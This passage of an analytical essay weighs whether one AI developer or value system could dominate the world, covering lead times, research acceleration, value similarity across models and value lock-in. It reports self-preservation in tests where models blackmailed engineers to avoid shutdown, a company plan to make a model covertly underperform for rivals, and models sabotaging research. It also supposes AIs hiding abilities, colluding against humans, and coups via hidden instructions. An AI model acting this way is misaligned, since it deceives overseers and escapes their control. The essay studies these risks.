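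Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so the gap between the best of them and the leading models indicates how far behind everyone else has to be. Mantell and Stewart report that on a version of the index for cybersecurity, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. A gap of six and a half months would make the leaders about 3.5 times as able if general ability doubled every 3.6 months, but more than 200 million times as able if it doubled every week. Open-weight models therefore limit a leader's advantage only while progress is fairly slow.

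### What public scores leave out

Public scores cover only the models that companies let outsiders test. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to paying customers but gave Mythos 5.2, the same model without its safeguards, only to vetted groups. A company can also use a model for its own research long before releasing it, or never release it. Two companies might therefore have equal public scores while one is using a model internally that is three months ahead.

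High scores also don't show that a model can replace workers. Hong tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real work from Epoch, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In an earlier round, which Mantell and Stewart describe, the best models did well at coding and data analysis but badly at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. A leading developer that still needs people for such work can't progress as fast as its computers alone would allow.

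The leading developer is not necessarily the strongest power in its own country. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its Fable and Mythos models from all users after the US government intervened over a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second*, the company complied even though it thought the problem minor and disputed the government's reasons. A company that has to obey such a demand can't prevent threats to its own supremacy, so it is not a singleton in Bostrom's sense. A state that controls a leading company is a more plausible candidate, at least for now.

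### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Yudkowsky expected a lead to grow because AI would improve AI, and there is now some evidence that it does. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI and ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation.

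The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

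A company might also suddenly improve faster for reasons other than AI speeding up its research. In May 2026, Todd considered an earlier jump in Anthropic's scores in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He suggested that the company might have been catching up after falling behind, or might have made an unusually large increase in computing power that it couldn't repeat. He doubted that AI had made its researchers three times as productive. METR's study deserves more weight because it came later and had access to internal data, but METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025.

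The parts of research that AI can't yet do limit how far the acceleration can go. Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that work other than coding can limit the benefit of faster coding. Suppose researchers spend half their time on coding and half on other, equally necessary work. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, they can do about 1.8 times as much research. Even if coding took no time, they could do only twice as much. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

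METR's tests suggest that judgement is one such limit. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. But Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

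Whether one developer can gain a decisive lead depends heavily on whether it alone speeds up. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and then doubles its research pace while its rival's stays the same. After a year, the leader has made 24 months of progress at the old pace and the rival has made 12, so the lead has grown to 15 months. If ability doubles every 3.6 months at that pace, the leader is then about 18 times as able as its rival. If both companies double their pace, the leader stays three calendar months ahead, but that gap now equals six months of progress at the old pace, so the leader is about 3.2 times as able.

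METR studied only Anthropic, so its assessment doesn't show which of these is happening. The tie between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that OpenAI is keeping up, unless Anthropic's unreleased models are far ahead of its public ones.

### What widens a lead and what closes it

Computing power can make up for worse methods. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates that better training algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, and that improvements made after the main training run add another threefold gain. Together these make a ninefold gain a year, or about 1.7-fold in three months, so a rival could roughly cancel a three-month lead in methods by using 1.7 times as much computing power as the leader. If AI doubled the pace of these improvements, the rival would need three times as much.

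Export controls on chips could widen a lead because they make it harder for a rival to compensate in this way. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that disruptions to the supply of semiconductors would hurt China more than the United States. But chips still get through, and the same newsletter describes trade data suggesting that smugglers took about $3 billion worth to China through Malaysia. The supply of chips also limits the leader, because building a chip factory or a power station takes years, even if the leader's AI may find a better algorithm in an afternoon.

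Leading companies have become more secretive too. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that could speed up other developers. It also planned to make Claude Fable 5 covertly perform worse for researchers who used it to develop competing AI, but dropped the plan before the withdrawal in June. The plan would have let Anthropic sell its model while denying rivals much of the benefit.

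However, a rival can train its own model on the answers of a better one. It can also hire people who know how the better model works, and such people can start a rival themselves, as several of OpenAI's staff did when they left and founded Anthropic. Rivals can also spy, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than the price of any other transformative technology in history, so followers can soon afford capabilities that only the leader had before.

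These forces have so far kept the leading companies close together. In a 2023 pitch deck, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". It's too early to judge the later cycles, but Google's recovery in autumn 2026 suggests the race is still open.

However, nearly every way of closing a lead takes time. Hiring a researcher, stealing a model or training on a rival's answers takes weeks or months. If ability doubles every 3.6 months, these methods are fast enough for a rival to keep up. If it doubles every week and stealing a model takes two months, the leader's current model will be more than 200 times as capable as the stolen one by the time the theft is complete. So how close developers are now is good evidence about the near future, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if growth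 became ten times as fast.

### Dominance without a foom

A slow transition to powerful AI would make it harder for one developer to win suddenly but wouldn't guarantee a multipolar world. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a debate between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who defended gradual change. Christiano predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in one year. Governments would then see the change coming, and ordinary political and economic competition would mostly determine the outcome. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

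Christiano reasoned that someone will build an AI that is mediocre at improving AI before anyone builds one that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that some technologies, such as nuclear bombs, have no useful weaker version. He also thought that economic output could be a misleading guide to AI's abilities, because regulation might keep useful AI off the market and a deceptive AI might hide its abilities until it was ready to act. Because an AI might hide its abilities in this way, smooth growth can't by itself rule out a sudden takeover.

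Even if Christiano is right, one country could gradually outgrow the rest. Suppose two economies start the same size, and one grows 3% a year and the other 1.5%. After 70 years, the faster one is about 2.8 times as large. If AI raised these rates to 30% and 15%, the faster economy would reach the same lead in a little over eight years. The leader might then make its advantage harder to reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it could buy up scarce minerals and the best sites for power generation, build huge solar farms on the high seas or in space before others arrived, or use its influence to write international rules in its favour.

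A lead in software might take much longer to become a military lead. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find hidden missiles or build a perfect missile defence, but the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligence. If Fearon is right, a country could have by far the best AI and the largest economy and still be unable to dominate its nuclear-armed rivals.

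Several states might also combine their strength. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes writers who think that whoever first builds superintelligence will dominate the world. Some of them hope that a coalition of democracies will build it first. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, thinks a lead of "mere months" could be enough if AI goes quickly from human level to far beyond it. He proposes that once the coalition has clearly won, it should offer China and others a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would accept limits on the spread of superintelligence. If the coalition could enforce the deal against everyone, it would be a singleton made up of many states.

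The other side would have to accept the offer, and a state that expects to lose may prefer to fight while it still can. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a coming shift in power can make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear is mistaken. They think China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but that American policy could provoke it to do so.

A small group could also use AI to seize power within one country. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers, police and officials who might refuse an order. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that automated forces built for total loyalty would remove that check. The person who took control of them could be the head of government, or an engineer who had hidden instructions in their software. Amadori and colleagues raise the possibility of such "snap coups" even in a democracy that has just won the race.

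A coup of this kind doesn't require a lead over rival developers, because the conspirators only have to overpower their own country's institutions. But it creates a singleton only if that country can already dominate the others or later becomes able to. The danger is greatest in the country that is pulling ahead, where a few people could go from controlling one company to controlling the country, and then the world, without a foom at either step.

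### How the 2008 predictions have fared

In 2023, readers on the forum LessWrong reviewed the foom debate to see whose predictions had done better. The most detailed scoring gave Hanson a slight advantage, though several people disagreed with it. The table lists the scoring's main judgements and how they look at the end of 2026.

| Question | Who did better, as of 2023 | At the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
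| Would entering facts by hand, as in Cyc, lead to powerful AI? | Yudkowsky, who said no | Unchanged |
| Would AI arrive before copies of human brains? | Yudkowsky, who said yes | More clearly Yudkowsky |
| Would AI need enormous computing power? | Hanson, who stressed hardware more | Unchanged |
| Would improvements to one AI help others? | Hanson, who said yes | Still Hanson, but less clearly |
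| Would AI need the knowledge humans have built up? | Unclear | Hanson for language models |

Computing power was the clearest point in Hanson's favour. Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that a desktop computer of the time could run a mind about as intelligent as a human's. Since then, AI progress has depended on vast increases in computing power, which someone who accepted his guess would not have expected.

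Developers settled on similar designs, as Hanson predicted, and a published improvement to one language model usually helps with others. But some readers were already objecting in 2023 that companies mostly train each new model from scratch, and that merging what two models have learned generally works only if they started from the same model. The leading companies have since become more secretive. Ideas still spread, but the most valuable ones may now spread more slowly than when researchers published nearly everything.

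The 2023 scoring also left out how wrong Hanson was about timing. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. He thought the AI boom of the time looked much like earlier ones, and he expected intelligence to come from many tools, none of them fully general. Linford reports that seven years later Fable 5.2 produced a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, and the same model writes software and answers questions on almost any subject. A century now looks very unlikely, though it isn't strictly refuted, because no model can do everything a person can. Yudkowsky deserves credit for taking an early arrival seriously, but he didn't predict one, since he had given no date in 2008.

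Yudkowsky's argument about feedback also looks stronger than it did in 2023, because AI now seems to be speeding up AI research. But Hanson told AI Impacts that progress was unlikely to be "lumpy", meaning it would come in many small steps rather than a few huge ones. The steady doubling of time horizons fits his prediction well.

Hanson and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about whether one project would leave all the others behind, and the evidence so far favours Hanson. Two companies are tied for the lead, a third was recently close behind, and anyone can download a model about half a year old. But Yudkowsky's prediction has not yet been tested, because it was about an AI that improves itself past a critical point, and METR's evidence suggests that people still supply much of the judgement in AI research.

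### Observations that would settle the dispute

The most useful numbers to follow are the lead and the doubling time together. With a three-month lead, the doubling time has to fall to about two weeks before the leader is 100 times as able as its rivals. If it falls that far and rivals still match each new model within days, Hanson is right about how ability spreads. If the lead instead stays at months, Yudkowsky's forecast becomes much more likely, even if every company goes on improving.

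Outsiders would need to know about unreleased models to calculate either number properly. Companies could tell an independent body when each internal model first reached a given score. METR or another evaluator could also study several companies with the same access METR had at Anthropic. A speed-up at all of them would suggest that the gains are shared, while a speed-up at only one would be the start of the kind of lead Yudkowsky predicted.

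A developer could also test whether AI research can speed itself up by keeping its chips and staff constant for several months while its AI systems improve the next models. If each improvement took longer than the last, the feedback would be weakening, and the company would need more hardware to stay ahead. If the improvements came faster each time, hardware and human researchers would no longer be limiting progress. AI would probably need better judgement before that could happen, so an early sign would be the first AI-designed test that METR's staff find useful.

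A clear lead in AI ability would not by itself show that a developer had decisive power over its rivals. The strongest evidence would be the ability to disable rivals' nuclear forces, or control of so much of the world's chip production that nobody else could train a competitive model. Observers could probably see control of chip production developing, because chip factories are hard to hide. But a government that could disable its rivals' nuclear forces would have strong reason to keep that secret until it acted.

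## Would many AI systems hold many different values?

Even if no developer gains a decisive lead, several powerful AIs might share one set of values. A company can run a million copies of a model, all with the same weights, the numbers developers adjust in training to determine how the model behaves. Rival companies train on much of the same text and use similar methods to turn a text predictor into an assistant. They also aim for similar results. Anthropic, in its constitution for Claude, and OpenAI, in its Model Spec, both ask their models to help users, be honest, avoid serious harm and accept human oversight.

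### Counting value systems instead of AIs

A useful count would treat AIs with the same values as one and give little weight to value systems with little power behind them. One way to do this is to square each value system's share of power, add up the squares and divide one by the total:

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

Political scientists use the same formula to work out the effective number of parties in a parliament. If five value systems have equal power, N is 5. If one has 99% of the power and a hundred others split the rest, N is only about 1.02.

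Suppose, purely for illustration, that four developers' AIs have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of all power. If each developer's AIs have different values, the squares of the shares add up to 0.30, so there are about 3.3 effective value systems (1/0.30). If the two largest groups have the same values, they count as one value system with 70% of the power. The squares then add up to 0.54, and the effective number falls to about 1.9. The number of AIs each developer runs doesn't affect these results as long as the shares of power and the values stay the same.

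The formula treats any two value systems as either identical or completely different, but real ones overlap. An adjusted version gives each pair a similarity s, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical, and replaces the sum of squares with the sum of pᵢ × pⱼ × sᵢⱼ over all pairs, including each value system paired with itself. With the same four shares, N drops from 3.3 to about 1.5 if every two different value systems have a similarity of 0.5, and to about 1.2 if they have a similarity of 0.8.

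How similar two AIs' values appear depends heavily on the measure. Nearly everyone prefers health to illness, so a questionnaire full of such choices would make a communist and a libertarian look almost identical. A high similarity score between two AIs means little unless we know how two people would score on the same scale.

### Similar answers

The best-known evidence that AI models resemble one another comes from the text they write. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests from real users and sampled 50 answers to each. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. Among the 25 models they describe in detail, the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by competing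 companies in China and the United States, used some of the same phrases to advertise an imaginary range of phone cases.

Jiang and colleagues gave only one reference point for their similarity scores, which was that answers to unrelated requests are typically about 11% similar. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) added another, using answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared. Two answers to the same request that expressed different ideas were typically 70% to 72% similar, because they had the same subject and much the same style. The lowest averages between different models are at about that level.

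Some excess similarity remained. Among pairs of answers with different ideas, 20% to 32% were more than 80% similar, compared with 61% of the pairs in one of the original experiments. However, the pairs in that experiment came from the same model, so they are better evidence that a model repeats itself than that rival models give similar answers.

Models did agree strongly in one case, when asked for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from three companies, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. In the original researchers' data from 43 other models, 90.2% did. Schaeffer and colleagues also calculated an effective number of metaphors for the answers that settled on a single metaphor. It was about 1.9, using a different formula from the one above.

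Still, people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither study measured how often people would do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of them.

*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compares which sentences human readers and models pick out of a document. In a typical document of 70 sentences, each reader or model picked 14. Two readers had 4.1 of these in common and two models had 8.7, while two random selections would have had 2.8. As models became more capable, their agreement with readers rose until it matched the agreement between two readers, then stopped rising. Their agreement with one another kept rising, from 1.4 times the human level to 4.4 times.

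So models seem to agree more than people do about what matters in a text, but that isn't yet evidence about their values. Two politicians could underline the same sentences in a bill and then vote on opposite sides. Models could also refuse a request in the same words because their developers bought training data from the same supplier.

### Similar preferences

To measure values more directly, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. From each model's choices, they estimated a utility for every outcome, a number that is higher the more the model prefers that outcome. The models that did best on a test of general knowledge had the most similar utilities, including across different families of models. Mazeika and colleagues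 suspect that overlapping training text is the main reason.

They also found that most of the models had political views that were close together compared with those of a range of politicians, based on 150 proposals for American policy. However, they used another language model to simulate the politicians' answers.

Some of the apparent convergence might come from models becoming more consistent, rather than from their preferences changing. Weaker models more often contradicted themselves by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The largest models did this in fewer than 1% of cases. Random inconsistency lowers the measured similarity between two models even if their underlying preferences are identical.

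Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, asked each of 106 models 150,000 questions and placed the results on the same ten-dimensional scale as those of about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. The largest distance between any two countries was 0.484. Most models were further than that from even their closest country, which counts against Hanson's claim that AIs will be human-like. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models share a narrow core of values at the edge of the human range.

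The evidence that models differ from people is stronger than the evidence that they agree with one another. The tight cluster of models appears in a map that squeezes ten dimensions into two, which can distort distances, and the models' highest-ranked values differ:

| Model or group | Three highest-ranked values |
|---|---|
| Human respondents overall | Universalism, power, conformity |
| GPT-4.1 | Stimulation, hedonism, self-direction |
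| Claude Opus 4.6 | Achievement, stimulation, conformity |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Universalism, hedonism, benevolence |
| DeepSeek Chat | Stimulation, self-direction, achievement |

Here "universalism" means concern for all people and for nature, and "stimulation" means novelty and excitement. It is hard to believe that pleasure's second place in Gemini's ranking would guide what Gemini did with real power. But if these rankings are too strange to count as evidence of disagreement, we shouldn't put much trust in the shared core either, since it comes from the same answers.

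Models can also behave differently when someone pushes them to go against their training. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) compares one leading model from each of six developers on identical questions. When pressed in this way, GPT-5 answered but declined to share its reasoning in 99 of 100 cases, while the other five models never did this in 500 cases. The difference might come from a company rule about keeping a model's reasoning private, and two companies can have different rules about that while wanting the same kind of world.

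Developers could make their models' values differ more. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a statement of intended values, then on the usual examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which statement their documents discussed. Mazeika and colleagues also shifted a model's preferences towards those of a simulated citizens' assembly. A government that wanted an AI with its own national or religious values might therefore be able to get one, even if it trained the AI on the same internet text as everyone else used.

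Nobody can yet calculate N for real AIs, because nobody has measured both their shares of power and the similarity of their values on a scale that also applies to people. AIs' preferences overlap a good deal, so the studies suggest that N is smaller today than the number of leading developers, but they don't show that it is close to 1.

### Whether a model has one value system

All of this assumes that each model has its own values and that they stay much the same across situations. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with five models and over 1.2 million choices. The models answered each question on its own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Some of the questions were about countries, such as which of two had "better vibes" or was more democratic. The models' choices differed significantly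 in 37% of 300 comparisons between pairs of contexts. Context affected the smallest model least and Claude Sonnet 4.6 most.

They also repeated part of the earlier work on utilities with 50 outcomes. The broad order of the models' preferences stayed the same, but the rates at which they would trade one outcome for another changed by a median factor of about 2.5. With a change of that size, a model that valued one life in one region as much as two in another when answering a plain question might value it as much as five when writing a news article. Two models that agree on a plain questionnaire could therefore disagree sharply when carrying out tasks.

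This variety within models doesn't necessarily create much variety between them, because they may all shift in the same direction when the task changes. All five models, for example, leaned more towards poorer countries when writing a video script and more towards richer ones when answering a plain question. The tasks all involved writing or answering questions, so we can infer little from them about how an AI would allocate a budget or command a police force.

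Because a model's answers can change, Zhang and colleagues treated its values as a spread around an average. For 11 of the 21 models they describe in detail, that spread was smaller than the spread among people in any one country. By this measure, a model is still much less consistent than most people would expect a single mind to be.

Anthropic's research suggests that how far trained values extend depends on the kind of training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes fictional tests in which an AI could reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as sabotaging research. Claude Sonnet 4 originally acted unethically in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples of refusing in similar situations reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%, and more data lowered it to about 1%.

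A very different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, worked equally well with 1/28 as much data. This training also improved the model's behaviour on a separate, broader assessment. Training on situations close to the test was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

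So some training can give a model values that carry over to new situations. But seven months later, Lindsey, who leads Anthropic's work on how its models function internally, wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). The two findings are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues were describing their most successful methods on older models. Together they suggest that a developer can't assume its model will follow its published values in untested situations.

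Kutasov and colleagues think that a model without relevant safety training falls back on what it learned from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. They found that Claude behaved worse when the AI in the test had some other name. If they are right, rival models could be most alike in the situations their developers overlooked, because the companies trained them on much of the same text. Observing models in ordinary use might then overstate how many different value systems there would be in a crisis. This inference rests on tests of one company's models, though, and nobody seems to have checked whether models from different companies become more similar as situations get stranger.

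### Whether AIs would take the same side

AIs with identical preferences can still be opponents. Mazeika and colleagues worded some outcomes in terms of "you", such as you getting a pet parrot. If there were only one parrot, two copies of a model that chose this outcome would each want it for itself. Conversely, AIs with different values might unite against humans.

Many people who are less worried about AI reply that AIs form no natural coalition. An AI that cares only about mathematics and one that cares only about forests differ from each other as well as from humans. Running on similar chips gives them no reason to be loyal to one another. Either might do better by working with humans, who already control the courts, factories and power stations that it needs.

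Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that today's language models lack goals that could unite them. Living things try to survive because evolution eliminated those that didn't. A language model absorbs human values from text, but it gets its goals from users' prompts and has no drive of its own to survive or dominate. On this view, if two companies sued each other and both used copies of the same model, the copies would work for opposite sides.

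The tests described by Kutasov and colleagues count against this, because the models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. A model can apparently learn to act as if it wanted to survive without having evolved, perhaps by imitating characters in stories. Heylighen's argument also applies less well to AI successors, which might pursue long-term goals without being prompted.

A more serious reply to the coalition argument is that AIs with different values could still act together if they found a deal that each preferred to the alternatives. In 1772 Prussia, Austria and Russia were rivals with different aims, yet they agreed to divide large parts of Poland among themselves. AIs could likewise agree to cut humans out of their legal system, as Yudkowsky predicted, and divide up what humans own. They might later merge into one AI whose goals are a compromise between theirs.

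Whether they left humans out would depend partly on what humans could add to a coalition. Suppose any group with more than half of all power can defeat the rest and take everything. The table again uses invented shares of power, and humans have 10% in each row.

| Shares of power | Would human support ever decide the outcome? |
|---|---|
| AI A 46%, AI B 44%, humans 10% | Yes. Either AI can win with human help |
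| AI A 55%, AI B 35%, humans 10% | No. AI A can win alone |
| AIs A, B and C 30% each, humans 10% | No. Any two AIs can win without humans, and one AI with human help still loses |

In the first case, humans have a strong position despite their small share, and might be the preferred partner because they would accept less than the other AI. In the last case, more AIs share power more evenly, but humans have nothing to offer that could change the result. More AI value systems can therefore leave humans with less bargaining power. However, real conflicts seldom have such a sharp threshold, and AIs might prefer an orderly world to a fight over who gets everything, as Hanson expects.

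Some evidence already suggests that AIs can cooperate without being instructed to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes large-scale coordination among AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation. But this doesn't show that AIs with different values would cooperate, because most of the agents were running on the same model. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that a second model accounted for only about 5% of the activity. If we treat each model's share of the activity as its share of power, the group would have about 1.1 effective value systems, even if the two models had completely different values.

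A deal among AIs that really differed would be harder to keep, because each would have to trust the others. They might build that trust by examining one another's code and weights, as Yudkowsky suggested, but it isn't clear that an AI could read another's goals from its weights any better than researchers can now. They would also find it harder to keep their plans secret. If ten AIs were planning to act against humans and each had an independent 10% chance of warning them, the chance of at least one warning would be about 65%, compared with 10% if all ten were copies that made the same decision. Rival companies' models probably fall in between, since they learned from much of the same text. A warning would help only if humans still had enough power to act on it, and an AI would have more reason to give one if humans could offer it a better deal than its partners had.

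## Would a plurality of AI values last?

If several AI powers start out with different values, they might merge after a few decades, or one might conquer the rest. Each might also freeze its own values, so that the variety survived but nobody could change anybody else's mind. How likely these outcomes are depends partly on whether AI makes it possible to keep values fixed for a very long time, which no human government has managed.

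### What it would take to keep values fixed

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, defines global value lock-in and makes the most detailed case that it could be achieved. The paper assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and makes three claims. An institution could store a detailed account of its values without losing any of it. With enough investment, AIs could run the institution faithfully until something outside stopped them or following its values meant stopping. Such an institution could last for millions of years, perhaps trillions, if most of the major powers backed its creation and let it arm itself against attack.

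These claims are about what is feasible, not what is likely. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goals its founders could never change.

Storing the values is the easier part. Writing preserves only a little of what a person thinks, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. An institution with AGI could instead store a whole mind, such as a copied human brain or an AI that had discussed borderline cases at length with the founders. When a hard case came up, the institution would start the stored mind and ask it. Computers can compare several copies and repair any that differ, and copies kept on different continents would survive a local disaster. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

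But an AI with a job to do has to learn about the world, and if its values are tangled up with everything else it knows, learning may change them. Error correction doesn't prevent this, because the hardware hasn't made a mistake. It has correctly carried out a process that happened to alter the AI's goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several checks:

- For an important decision, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original AI and tells it only what it needs to know. It also resets its ordinary workers often.
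- Several fresh copies hear the evidence and arguments in different orders. If their verdicts depend on the order, something besides the original values is affecting them.
- An AI that has to learn a great deal, such as a research engineer, works under copies that have learned less and must approve each new design. They also keep retesting it, for example in simulated crises that it can't distinguish from real ones.
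- Many AIs with slightly different backgrounds judge the same question independently, and the majority decides.

MacAskill compares using fresh copies to the Supreme Court calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the American constitution meant.

Language models are already reset routinely. Heylighen notes that a model's weights stay frozen after training, so an upsetting conversation with one user doesn't affect its answers to another. But Trhlik and colleagues found that a model's preferences can shift with the kind of text it is writing, so frozen weights don't guarantee consistent judgements. A freshly reset judge might likewise give different verdicts depending on how someone presented the case, so the institution would need to vary the briefings.

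If a question kept dividing the copies, a cautious institution could choose a safe but imperfect answer and stop its AIs from reconsidering the question. It could also halt philosophy, or even technology. Even incoherent values might last forever under a regime that never let anyone examine them.

### Three copies and a vote

Suppose three copies of an AI judge the same case, and each has a 1% chance of getting it wrong by the institution's own standards. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of them are wrong is

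3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03%. With five copies, it falls to about 0.001%.

Now suppose that a tenth of each copy's errors come from a flaw that all the copies share. They then all go wrong together in 0.1% of cases. Three copies give a wrong majority about 0.12% of the time, four times as often as before, and even a thousand copies would still be wrong 0.1% of the time. If the copies share all their errors, voting leaves the error rate at 1%.

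Copies of one AI would probably share many flaws, since they have the same weights. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that voting can eliminate effectively random drift. An institution could add AIs from other developers to the vote, but it would have to trust them, and models from rival companies may share many of the same flaws.

The harm from an error also depends on whether the original AI is kept. If fresh copies of the original decide the next case, a wrong verdict affects one decision and leaves the stored values unchanged. But if the AIs vote on the design of their successors and then discard the original, errors can accumulate. If each handover has a 0.03% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one bad handover reaches 50% after about 2,300 handovers. For an institution that replaced its AIs every year, that would take about 2,300 years, far short of a million. Keeping the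 original to check against therefore matters more than the vote.

### How confident the case is

Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storage and defence solid. They are less certain that developers could align AIs well enough and keep them from drifting. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they can't show that they have found every possible source of drift. They are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could achieve it by giving up all progress. Setting aside the danger of meeting aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

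They allow one large exception. Institutions that keep doing ambitious philosophy might all end up behaving much the same way, whatever values they started with. In that case, only institutions that refused to investigate some questions could keep whichever values they liked.

All this applies to an institution without serious rivals. It can use AIs that are worse than the best possible ones, because it can ban the better ones, and it can spend a lot of time and money on testing. A power with rivals can't count on being able to do either. If it keeps the same AIs for a century, its rivals may overtake it, and if it replaces them quickly, it has less time to check what the new ones value.

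### Why earlier regimes changed

Past governments have failed to last for reasons that may not apply to AIs. *AGI and Lock-in* discusses four sources of instability, without claiming the list is complete. The table shows which would probably remain if AIs ran the state and were reliably loyal to it.

| Source of change | In a singleton | In a multipolar AI world |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Gone, unless aliens arrive | Survives until treaties or strong defences prevent it |
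| Ageing and death | Gone | Mostly gone, but competition may force powers to replace old AIs |
| Technologies that favour new values | Weak, and gone once nothing important is left to invent | Survives until nothing important is left to invent |
| Rebellion | Gone | Rare, unless a rival helps the rebels |

Foreign intervention ended the Aztec empire after about a century and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. A singleton would face no foreign powers, except perhaps aliens, and the models favoured by Finnveden and colleagues suggest that humanity won't meet any for billions of years. In a multipolar world, an AI power could lose a war, or some of its population could adopt a neighbour's ideas.

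The evidence on ageing and death is mixed. Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But the researcher Anders Sandberg estimates that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, so most must lose power for other reasons. AIs needn't age, though companies already retire their models after a few years because better ones exist. Each replacement is a little like a new generation, since the developers have to instil the values again. A singleton could stop replacing its AIs, but a power with rivals might not risk it.

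New technologies can change which values help their holders. They can also help new ideas spread, as printing did for Protestantism. These effects matter most between groups of similar strength, where a small advantage can decide who wins. A singleton with any number of loyal AIs is unlikely to lose its position because an invention suits a powerless minority. Among equal rivals, however, a power whose values forbade using the invention could fall behind.

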